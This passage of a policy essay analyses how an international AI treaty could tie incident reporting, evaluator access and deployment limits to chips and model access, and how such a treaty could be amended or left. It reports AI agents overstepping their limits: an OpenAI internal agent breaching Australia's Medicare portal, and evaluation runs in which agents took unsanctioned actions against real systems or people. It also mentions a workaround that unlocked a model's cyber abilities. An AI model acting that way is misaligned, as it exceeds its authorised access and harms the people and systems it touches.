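A government can report only what its developers tell it, so it first needs a law requiring them to report. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice gives them 2 days from becoming aware of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 10 days for a death. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

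Two governments could comply with these laws and still report different events. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison that found California's central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterpart in EU law. It also found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. A treaty would therefore need its own list of reportable events.

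The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal shows where the time goes. An OpenAI agent got into the portal on 18 June 2026, US time, and OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out day by day, make it possible to divide up the delay:

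- OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, during a review of billions of agent runs.
- The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
- The email went to a public inbox for security tips, where staff saw it the next day. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only the middle period. If the EU code's five-day deadline had run from 12 August, Australia would have known by 17 August instead of 10 September. To shorten the first period, a treaty would have to require developers to keep records of what their agents do and search them promptly. That is expensive, as OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents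 by Australian inquiry*. The last nine days were Australia's own delay, which a government could mostly avoid by naming one office to receive reports at any hour.

It is also doubtful that existing laws covered the breach. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had reached patient records. After a separate episode, OpenAI said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning unintended actions by AI systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed the EU code.

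Other governments can rarely observe a failure to report. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the Australian inquiry that the breach might not have come to light if the company had not sent its email. A treaty should therefore make it a violation for a government or its developer to conceal a known incident or report it late, or for the developer not to keep the required records. It should not punish honest ignorance. Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts, and had learned that it is better to inform people with partial information. A treaty could require a short first notice within days and a full report later.

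If a government lost chips whenever it reported a few days late, it would have a reason not to report at all. A missed deadline should lead to something milder, such as an outside audit of the developer's records. Members could reserve the loss of chips for deliberate concealment. Discovering concealment might take years, but members could then act within weeks, because the dates are easy to establish once the incident is known.

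Even this would have failed in the Australian case, because the United States government would have owed the report, and Australia depends on the United States for chips. Australia could have withheld only access to its own market, for example by refusing to buy OpenAI's services for its public agencies.

### Evaluation access

The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand the access they need. In most other places, evaluators need the developer's consent. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to get around the model's safeguards before its release in June 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded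 evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company instead of testing a finished model from a distance. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but either company can withdraw its commitment.

Almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues examined also lacks the power to act on what it finds. Testing also creates risks. The British institute recorded 19 cases, in ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A treaty that admits foreign evaluators would have to state who reports such an incident and who pays for the damage.

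The main obstacle is that evaluators need material that competitors and spies also want. To judge a model's risks, evaluators may need to examine its safeguards, its internal workings and records of how the company uses it. The same material could help a rival developer build a better model or a foreign intelligence service attack one. The US order of June 2026 shows how far a government may go to prevent this. It barred even foreigners who worked for Anthropic from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Under the order, British evaluators who had tested Fable 5 before its release could not have used it again until the order ended. Each party to a treaty would have to exempt accredited evaluators from its export controls, or its own law could force it to break the treaty.

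Arms control offers a partial precedent for evaluating AI systems without exposing secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment and remove confidential papers, but it must then try to show the inspectors by other means that it is complying. An AI treaty could similarly let foreign evaluators run agreed tests on the developer's own computers and take away only the results. For the most dangerous capabilities, the national institute could run the tests while foreign evaluators watched. Each added restriction would protect more secrets but give the other parties less reason to trust the results.

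Evaluators would also have to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use. They could compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and later compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. This works only if someone trustworthy can take the second fingerprint from the company's servers. Records of computer use would help reveal undeclared models. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run would answer too late. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing.

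A refusal to admit evaluators is easier to prove than a concealed incident, because the evaluators know whether they got in. The treaty could define a breach as missing the deadline for access, presenting a model other than the one named, or withholding a listed record. A clear refusal would justify cutting off a member's supply of new chips and its access to other members' models. With short deadlines in the treaty, this could happen in about seven weeks.

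### Deployment limits

To enforce a deployment limit, a government needs an official with the power to stop a release and a test for deciding when to do so. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The US government had no law written for this purpose, so it used export controls in June. It has also relied on requests. According to DW, it asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

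The June dispute had no agreed test to settle it. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials pointed to a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result. The company accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set in law and based on technical facts. If two governments disagreed like this under a treaty, suppliers would not know whether to keep sending chips.

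A public release is at least easy to see, so when a company starts selling a model that has not passed its test, other members can ban the model from their markets the same day. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can also withdraw it within hours.

Internal use is much harder to control because a developer can use a powerful model for research or programming without offering it to any customer. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a limit on public release would not have prevented the breach. Existing law places few limits on internal use. The AI Act's preamble largely exempts models that a company uses purely for its own processes, while California requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. OpenAI has set itself a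 stricter rule for its Astra model, which must pass an alignment evaluation before more of the company's staff and systems may use it. A treaty could make such an evaluation mandatory by defining deployment to include internal use above a certain scale. Members could verify compliance only with evaluators inside the company, so this part of the deployment limit depends on evaluation access. Governments would resist this requirement most strongly for military models.

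Releasing a model's weights is a public act, but nobody can reverse it. A state that has refused evaluators can regain its chips by admitting them, whereas a state whose developer has published a forbidden model can do nothing to restore compliance. The treaty would need a fixed-length penalty for this breach, and the penalty could only deter the next release. The model also has to be tested before publication, since any limit imposed afterwards would bind only people who chose to obey it.

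### Withholding chips and computing power

The US government already decides who may buy the best AI chips, and on 16 November 2026 it extended its control to computing power that foreign companies rent. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit equals the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

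Several features of the rule would be useful in a treaty. It applies to subsidiaries of the restricted companies as well as their headquarters. It can cover chips already installed in a data centre if the data centre later rents them to a restricted customer. If a data centre refuses to disclose enough about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, as the law firm Katten notes in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so the supplier cannot protect itself by failing to ask.

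The rule was not designed to reward safety, and it treats companies according to where they are headquartered, whatever access they give to evaluators. Singapore joined both the Call for Control and Pax Silica, but the rule requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil because US officials see a high risk that buyers will divert the chips.

It also shows how slowly a government may withdraw computing power from existing customers. Data centres that already serve restricted companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence. A suspension under a treaty could be faster if rental contracts allowed for it in advance, because a data centre operator can close an account at once. Chips that a state has already bought keep working, so its developers would notice a halt in chip sales only gradually, as competitors obtained newer ones.

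A court might find that the US government lacks the legal power to withhold some rented computing power. The Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and a bill to give it that authority has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that the department's authority for parts of its rule on remote access is unclear. If a treaty relied on that authority, a data centre company could ask an American court to block a suspension of access, even if every treaty member had approved it. Supplying countries would need clear laws before they promised to withhold rented computing power.

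Such a control would probably have to block access to a large amount of computing power. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. A former OpenAI researcher also claims that four Chinese companies developed their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. If a suspended state could obtain computing power this easily, the suspension would put little pressure on it.

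### Withholding access to models

Access to a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's servers, can end much faster. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and began removing access to both models that day. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

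The order was fast but imprecise. Anthropic could not single out foreign users, so it cut off Americans too. A treaty could make suspension more practical by applying it to companies and agencies established in the offending state, whose accounts a provider can usually identify. Some would still have indirect access through products that many other businesses build with these models.

The US government restored access in stages. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. By then Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, and on the same day it promised to give government evaluators earlier access to new models. Neither side said that this promise was a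 condition for lifting the controls, and Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. Still, the episode was the closest thing in 2026 to an exchange of evaluation access for permission to sell a model.

Foreign companies lost two important models because of a dispute between Washington and a US developer, and their governments could not have prevented it. A state that admits evaluators in return for model access would want the treaty to forbid suspending that access for unrelated reasons, or at least to require compensation. The United States might not accept that restriction, because it would limit its options in an emergency.

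Models with public weights further reduce the value of hosted access. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that these models trailed the best closed models by about four months on average. If that holds, a state that loses hosted access can soon run a public model as capable as those it lost, though it will still trail the newest ones. The average may understate the loss in some fields, such as cybersecurity. The state would also need chips to run the public model for many users, so losing both chips and hosted access would hurt more than losing either alone.

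Other benefits cannot or should not be withheld. Protection from AI-enabled pandemics and power failures is a public good, so it reaches non-members too. Members could refuse to share warnings about a dangerous flaw, but this would leave unwarned hospitals and power companies easier to attack, and the damage could spread back to members. Withholding training for a state's evaluators may also make that state less able to perform its duties.

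### An example: the postponed evaluators

Suppose twenty states have joined a treaty that gives them chips and model access in return for accepting all three duties. One member has a large AI developer but imports its chips. It reports incidents promptly, and its chips arrive on time. But when evaluators ask to examine the developer's new model, the government says their security checks are unfinished, and it gives the same answer two weeks later.

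The treaty could deal with the delay according to the following timetable. The deadlines are only illustrative.

| Day | What happens | What would break the tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Evaluators request access, which the state must give within 14 days | The treaty sets no deadline |
| 15 | The treaty's secretariat sends a notice, and the state has 14 days to comply or offer a permitted alternative | Only another government can start the procedure, and none wants to offend the state |
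| 29 | Three technical experts begin to examine whether the evaluators received the required access | The state can block the experts' appointment |
| 43 | The experts find that it did not give access | The state can decide for itself that national security excuses it |
| 50 | All suppliers stop new chip licences, rented computing and hosted models for the developer | Suspension needs a vote that an ally can veto, or each supplier decides alone |
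| 90 | The state admits the evaluators | |
| 97 | The evaluators confirm that they have access, and the suspension ends | A rival supplier can delay the restoration |

The experts' independence depends partly on how the parties choose them. The WTO lost its appeals body because one member could block appointments. To avoid this, the parties could agree on a list of experts when the treaty takes effect and draw three names by lot for each case.

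The state would probably use national security as its excuse for delaying evaluators. World trade law permits a government to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, and the United States maintains that no panel may review such a decision. The same words in an AI treaty would let the state postpone access indefinitely. The treaty should instead list the permitted restrictions, such as requiring tests to take place on the developer's premises, and let the experts decide whether the state offered access under one of them.

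Members could prevent a veto by making suspension automatic unless a large majority votes to stop it. The UN Security Council used this method in its 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. If a participant in the nuclear agreement complained of serious non-compliance, earlier sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China denied that this was lawful.

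An automatic decision by the treaty's members is not enough if national officials can still choose whether to license the chips. The US Commerce Department reviews applications under its November rule case by case. If officials could still do that after the experts' finding, they might license the chips because the buyer was an important ally, much as suppliers exempted India from the nuclear rules in 2008. Each supplying country's law would have to require officials to refuse the licence after such a finding.

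The suspension applies only to the developer and corporate group that refused evaluators. Hospitals and universities in the same country keep their chips, which makes other members less reluctant to impose it. The duty to report incidents continues in both directions during the suspension.

Restoring the state's chip supply must be as predictable as suspending it. If restoration required a political vote, the state might admit the evaluators and still get no chips, so it would have less reason to admit them. A supplier might also vote against restoration because its own AI companies compete with the developer.

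Even if the procedure works perfectly, the state has 50 days without any penalty. If the developer can release its model during that time, the evaluators will arrive too late. The suspension lasts only 47 days, which has little effect on a developer that has just received a large delivery of chips. The treaty could correct this by forbidding release of a model until evaluators have finished, so that the developer loses sales for each day of delay. The treaty could also send a second postponement within two years directly to the experts. Neither change would stop the developer from using the model internally in the meantime.

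### What could members offer a country that already leads?

The example works because the offending state imports its chips. Other members could not threaten the United States in the same way, because it supplies them with chips and models.

Other governments do have something to bargain with, because the United States wants their help in enforcing its export controls. The November rule depends on foreign data centres knowing who their customers are. When US officials review licences for the five named countries, they consider how effective each country's controls are and how well it cooperates with them, so the United States already gives better treatment in return for enforcement. Other governments could offer to inspect data centres, share customer records and stop smuggled shipments, on condition that the United States gives evaluators access to its own developers. They would have to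 resist American pressure to do the same work without getting anything in return. The Commerce Department has warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the controls may face import restrictions.

This offer could probably not be part of a treaty that includes China, because Beijing is unlikely to accept safety duties in return for stricter enforcement of controls that deny chips to its own companies. China could offer the United States restraint. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so American evaluators can already test those models after release. A Chinese promise to test them before release would be worth more. In return, the United States could offer more chips or promise not to ban Chinese models with public weights, a step that Singh reports US policymakers have discussed. But Beijing may not value the chips enough, since Chinese companies have ordered few of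 the H200s they are already allowed to buy.

Market access is another possible benefit. Anthropic has said that it wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. If members accepted a single evaluation, developers could avoid separate tests in each market. How much this would save them is uncertain. Schwab and colleagues report the argument that separate national rules cost little, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents. They also report the opposing view, that the EU code requires safety measures in the model itself, which makes separate versions expensive. If the second view is right, a common test would save developers more and give them a stronger reason to ask Washington for a treaty. The decision would still be up to the US government, which opposes global governance of AI.

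None of these offers gives other members a quick and certain way to respond if the United States turns evaluators away. A large group of countries could close its markets to American models, but its own companies would then lose those models. For the United States, then, the tie between duties and benefits would depend mostly on whether it believed China was also complying.

### Which benefits could enforce which duties?

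The table gives the author's assessment of how well the threat of losing each benefit would enforce each duty. The assessment is for a state that imports chips and buys access to foreign models. For the United States, only the entries on market access would apply, and the threat would be weaker because the country is an important supplier.

| Duty | Chips | Rented computing and hosted models | Market access | Expertise |
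|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents | Weak: others may never learn of a concealed incident, and the penalty suits only deliberate concealment | Weak, for the same reason | Weak, but an injured state can act alone | Should continue, because it helps states detect incidents |
| Admit evaluators | Strong over time: refusal is easy to prove, but installed chips keep working | Strong: suspension can take effect within hours of a decision | Moderate: members can refuse models that nobody has examined | Should continue, unless it exposes secrets |
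| Test hosted models before public release | Moderate: the violation is visible, but the loss comes slowly | Moderate | Strong: members can ban the model the same day | Little effect |
| Test models before publishing their weights | Moderate as a deterrent, but nothing can undo the release | Weak: the published model replaces part of what the state loses | Weak: people can copy the model without buying it | Little effect |
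| Limit internal use | Weak unless evaluators work inside the company | Weak, for the same reason | Weak: there may be no product to ban | Little effect |

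## How could a package be updated, or left, without coming apart?

Any threshold or test for frontier AI that negotiators write into a treaty will soon need replacing. A limit on training compute, for instance, becomes weaker over time because better algorithms and data let developers build a more capable model within the same limit. But if each party may refuse any revision, a state that accepted the whole package can end up with only part of it, without ever making a reservation.

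### Ordinary amendment

Article 40 of the United Nations' Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the default procedure for treaties with many parties:

1. A party proposes an amendment, and all the contracting states receive notice of it.
2. Each of them may help decide what to do about the proposal and take part in negotiating the new text.
3. Each party then decides whether to accept the result, usually by ratifying it.
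4. The amendment binds only the parties that accept it. Between them and the parties that do not, the old text still applies.

Suppose an AI treaty has 20 members, and 14 of them accept an amendment that replaces an outdated test for cyberattack capabilities. The new test applies only between members that have both accepted it, which is 91 of the 190 possible pairs. The old test still applies to the other 99, even though 70 per cent of the members accepted the new one. If a different group of 14 accepts the next amendment, four versions of the treaty could be in use, and a common evaluation agency would then have to apply different tests to different members.

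In theory, an amendment differs from a side agreement because it is meant for all parties rather than only some of them. *Article 39. General rule regarding the amendment of treaties*, a commentary on the Vienna Convention, calls this distinction difficult to handle in practice. An amendment that only some parties accept has much the same effect as a side agreement.

Negotiators can replace Article 40 with a rule that an amendment binds either every member or none. Under the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, an amendment takes effect for every member once two-thirds have accepted it, and a member that cannot accept it may leave. This keeps all members bound by the same text, but amendments can take decades. A 1999 amendment to enlarge the agency's board still lacked enough acceptances 25 years later.

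### Tacit acceptance

Under tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect on a fixed date for every state that has not refused it in time. WHO members use this procedure for the International Health Regulations, binding rules on detecting and reporting outbreaks that have 197 parties. The latest major revision went through four steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2024 | The World Health Assembly adopted the amendments by consensus |
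| 19 September 2024 | WHO's director-general notified all parties, which started a ten-month period for refusals |
| 19 July 2025 | The period for refusals ended |
| 19 September 2025 | The amendments took effect for most parties |

Britain used the ten months for a domestic review and rejected none of the amendments, so it became bound by all of them, according to a government answer published by the UK Parliament.

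The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. In a joint statement published by HHS, the US health department, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. objected that the amendments expanded WHO's role in emergencies and would interfere with the country's right to make its own health policy. They also noted that the amendments would have bound the United States even though it was leaving WHO. Some of the government's reasons were false. Kennedy and his department claimed that WHO would be able to "order global lockdowns", but *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) reports that experts told FactCheck.org this was "entirely untrue".

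The United States had helped start this revision in January 2022, when an earlier administration proposed a broad set of amendments. A government that proposes an update may therefore be out of office before the deadline for rejecting it.

Ten other states rejected the 2024 amendments. Argentina, Israel and Italy seem to have had political reasons. The other seven said they needed parliamentary approval first, and they can withdraw their rejections once they have it. Ten months can therefore be too short even for a government that supports the amendments. Germany was one of the seven, although its government had praised them as a historic result in the Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*.

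The amendments introduced a new highest level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and the rejections make it unclear what WHO's declaration of one would mean for states that have not accepted that level. The amendments also have two timetables, because Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected an earlier amendment that shortened the waiting period. The 2024 amendments could not take effect for those three states before September 2026.

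The Regulations are stricter with a state that refuses part of an amendment than with one that refuses all of it. They treat a partial refusal as a reservation, and if at least a third of the other states object, the matter can go to the World Health Assembly. If a majority there finds the reservation incompatible with the Regulations' object and purpose, the amendment takes effect for that state only once it withdraws the reservation. But nobody can override a state that refuses the whole amendment. An AI package treaty that used tacit acceptance would need a clause under which a state that refuses an update to a duty also loses the benefits tied to that duty.

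### Adjustment by majority

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers without asking each government to ratify the change. They call this an adjustment, and it works as follows:

1. Expert panels assess the scientific, environmental, technical and economic evidence.
2. The treaty's secretariat sends a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before they meet.
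3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment.
4. The adjustment binds every party. Under the rule quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, it takes effect six months after the official notice, unless the parties decide otherwise.

In the original treaty, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals, which gave the largest users great influence. The London Amendment of 1990 (text published by UNEP, the UN's environment agency) replaced this condition with a double majority. The votes in favour must now include a majority of the developing countries that have extra time to comply and a majority of the other parties, so neither group can change the limits alone.

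A party that loses the vote cannot keep the old limit unless it leaves the whole Protocol, so an adjustment never splits the treaty into two versions. An adjustment also takes effect faster than an amendment. The parties adopted the first adjustments and an amendment together in London in June 1990. According to *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, just over eight months later. The amendment needed ratifications and did not take effect until August 1992. The parties again adopted both in Copenhagen in 1992. According to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, those adjustments bound all parties, while the amendment bound only those that ratified it.

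### Which procedure suits which decision

An AI treaty could use all three procedures, depending on how much harm it does if one state keeps the old rule.

| Procedure | Who is bound | Time in the example above | Suitable decisions in an AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment | Only those that accept, unless the treaty makes it all or nothing | 25 months (London Amendment) | New duties, new kinds of benefit, rules on breach and withdrawal |
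| Tacit acceptance | Everyone that does not refuse in time | 15 months (health regulations) | Reporting forms, contact offices, technical formats for records |
| Adjustment by majority | All parties | 8 months (first ozone adjustments) | Computing thresholds, versions of tests, the list of chips covered |

If one government keeps an old reporting form, the others can still read its reports, but if it keeps an obsolete test, its developers can release models that developers elsewhere have to hold back. Tests and thresholds therefore need an update procedure that binds every government.

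Benefits also go out of date, since a promise to license a particular chip loses value when a better one appears. If a majority could tighten the deployment limit but every supplier had to agree before the list of chips changed, importing states would gradually get less in return for the same obligations. The same vote should be able to update both the limit and the list.

Even eight months is slow for AI. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so a test could stay outdated for longer than China takes to catch up. The MIRI Technical Governance Team therefore proposes that, if waiting would create a security risk, a technical body could immediately change the computing thresholds, the permitted size of chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research. The change would apply for 30 days unless the coalition's Council objected.

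Governments resist binding adjustments because they must consent to rules before knowing their content. The United States objected to the review procedure in the law of the sea convention partly for this reason, and in 2025 it objected to health amendments that it was free to refuse. National courts may resist as well. In 2006 a US appeals court held that American courts could not enforce as law the Montreal Protocol parties' later decisions on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide. Those decisions were not formal adjustments, but the judges worried about letting an international body make domestic law after the Senate had approved the treaty.

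The stakes of an adjustment may also be higher for AI. The ozone adjustments change how much of a listed chemical a country may make or use, whereas a small change to an AI test could keep one company's most valuable product off the market. Negotiators could make the power to adjust more acceptable by limiting it, for example by requiring an independent technical assessment, allowing a threshold to change by no more than a fixed factor, and having each adjustment expire after two years unless the parties renewed it.

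A double majority would also reassure governments, but it could bring back the veto. One version would require a majority of the states with frontier developers and a majority of the rest. If only the United States and China were in the first group, both would have to agree, so either could block a decision.

### Withdrawal on notice

A state that loses an important vote may decide to leave. By default it has to leave the whole treaty, but it doesn't always have a right to do so. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right.

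Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give all other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state which events it means. (The treaty's text specifies three months, although Finke's appendix gives the period as six.) Nobody has to approve the party's reasons. The notice period mainly gives other governments time to negotiate or to prepare for the withdrawal.

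North Korea showed how a state can nearly avoid the notice period. It suspended its 1993 notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it ended the suspension and claimed that only one day of notice remained. Many parties still do not recognise the withdrawal as valid. An AI treaty could prevent this by requiring a state that suspends its notice to give the full period again if it later resumes its withdrawal.

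### When should limits on AI end?

Finke surveyed the exit rules of arms control and environmental treaties and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. The rules mostly cover states that want to leave early. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice, and the Paris climate agreement requires a year. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a state that is in an armed conflict when its notice period ends remains bound until the conflict is over. An AI treaty could similarly keep a state bound until any open investigation of its conduct has finished.

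Limits on AI raise the further question of when they are no longer needed. Finke considers an agreement among the NATO countries and China that caps the computing power used to train a model, and judges possible conditions for raising the cap by four criteria:

- **Accuracy**: whether the condition shows that the risks have really fallen, even when companies try to manipulate it
- **Preservation of sovereignty**: whether a state can still leave if its own assessment of AI changes
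- **Verifiability**: whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met
- **Precedent**: whether earlier treaties have used something similar successfully

The criteria appear here in Finke's order of importance. The ratings show how the main conditions compare:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
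| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Preparedness covers both AI safety research and society's ability to withstand harm from AI. It gets the highest rating for accuracy, but nobody has yet worked out how much progress would be enough. Finke therefore recommends imposing the limits at once and deciding later on the conditions for relaxing them. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions that address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years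 or end it.

This puts any state that wants the limits to lapse in a strong position. If the agreement expires after five years unless the parties act, that state only has to reject every proposed condition and refuse the extension. Negotiators could reverse the default, so that the limits continue until a large majority votes to relax them, but fewer states might then join. A package treaty would also have to specify what happens to the benefits if the limits lapse. If chip deliveries continued, importing states would still receive chips without having to limit deployment.

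Finke would also let a single state withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke mainly has in mind an outsider that obtains enough chips to match the leading members. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members could free themselves from the cap before the outsider's data centre was running. Four months is fairly short notice. Of 86 international agreements in a study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, about 28 per cent had a notice period of four months or less.

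An adjustment may be a better response to such an outsider. If the parties can raise the cap together within weeks, none of them has to leave to keep up, and incident reporting and evaluations can continue.

### Benefits that cannot be returned

The hardest problem with exit from a package treaty is that a state can give up its duties faster than it loses its benefits. Evaluators lose their right of entry on the day withdrawal takes effect, but the chips the state has installed keep running, and nobody can recall the model weights it has downloaded. General treaty law does not help the suppliers, because withdrawal ends future obligations without reversing what the parties have already done.

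In the ten-state game from the discussion of linkage, this can reward leaving. A member whose access to chips is worth 6 a year receives 11 a year in total, while a state outside with no chips receives 9. Suppose a state leaves, and its installed chips are worth 4 to it in the first year, 2 in the second and nothing after that, because they wear out and newer chips overtake them. It receives 13, 11 and 9 over three years, or 33 in total, the same as if it had stayed. A government that looks only two years ahead would therefore see a gain of 2 from leaving, although over four years it would lose 2.

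**Staged delivery** reduces the gain from joining, taking a large shipment and leaving. Suppliers could send chips every three months, but only while the buyer is performing its duties. They should stop shipments as soon as a state gives notice of withdrawal, so that it can't stockpile chips during the notice period, but the state should still have to admit evaluators until that period ends. Staged delivery does little about a member that leaves after ten years with full data centres. It also makes planning harder for the buyer, which may have to start building a data centre before it knows whether all the chips will arrive.

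**Leased computing** and hosted models leave the customer with almost nothing when access ends, because the supplier keeps the hardware and can close the account. But the customer then depends on a foreign government's goodwill, a serious drawback after the US order of June 2026. If the leased chips are in the customer's country, that country could keep them. Some researchers have proposed technical locks for this case. Treaty members would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and could stop it by withholding them. Finke does not assume such a system will exist.

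**Duties that survive withdrawal** would entitle evaluators to keep inspecting the chips that a former member received under the treaty. Suppliers of nuclear equipment have faced the same problem, because the inspection agreements required by the Non-Proliferation Treaty last only while a state remains a party. In 2009 the Security Council urged suppliers to require in their contracts that inspections of supplied items continue after withdrawal. A former member could still refuse inspections, in which case the surviving duty would mainly give other states a clear legal ground for penalties.

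**Return of equipment** is the most ambitious remedy. The Security Council also encouraged nuclear suppliers to reserve a right to demand their equipment back. The MIRI Technical Governance Team and the If Anyone Builds It draft would both require a departing state to help disable its large chip clusters. Inspectors could check the disabled chips against export records, but nobody can prove that a state has deleted its last copy of a model's weights. Weights are therefore a poor benefit to hand over under a package treaty, and hosted access is much safer.

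### Would a hard exit keep states out?

Governments value being able to leave a treaty, especially when their view of the risks may change within a year. Finke warns that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty. A government that can't leave openly may stay and cheat, which is worse for the other members because they keep sending it chips.

An easy exit can also deter states from joining. A government may hesitate to delay its own developers' models if a rival can collect chips for three years and then withdraw. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That treaty is better evidence for a long minimum term than for a ban on leaving. It bound its parties until the end of 1936, when it ended for all of them because Japan had given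 the required two years' notice.

As a compromise, a state's obligations on leaving could depend on what it has received. A member that has received no chips could leave after four months with no further obligations. A member that has received large clusters would have to accept inspections of those clusters until it had returned or disabled them, and the suppliers would refund the clusters' remaining value. New members could then join with little risk, and leaving would become harder only as their benefits grew.

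These rules would hardly affect the United States, which would be a supplier. If it left, the other members would lose the main benefit they had accepted their duties to get. The treaty would need a separate rule requiring suppliers to complete deliveries that members had already paid for and to keep hosted services running for a transition period. The other members should also be able to leave on the same day as the supplier, since otherwise they would still owe their duties after they stopped receiving chips.

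## Can a state outside a package claim its benefits as customary law?

A state that leaves a package treaty, or never joins it, may still get some of what the members traded for. If states generally follow one of the treaty's rules and accept it as law, the rule becomes customary international law, and outsiders can rely on it too. The United States has claimed rights at sea in this way since 1982. It uses the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea's rules on navigation and coastal resources but rejects those on seabed mining.

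### What a treaty gives to outsiders

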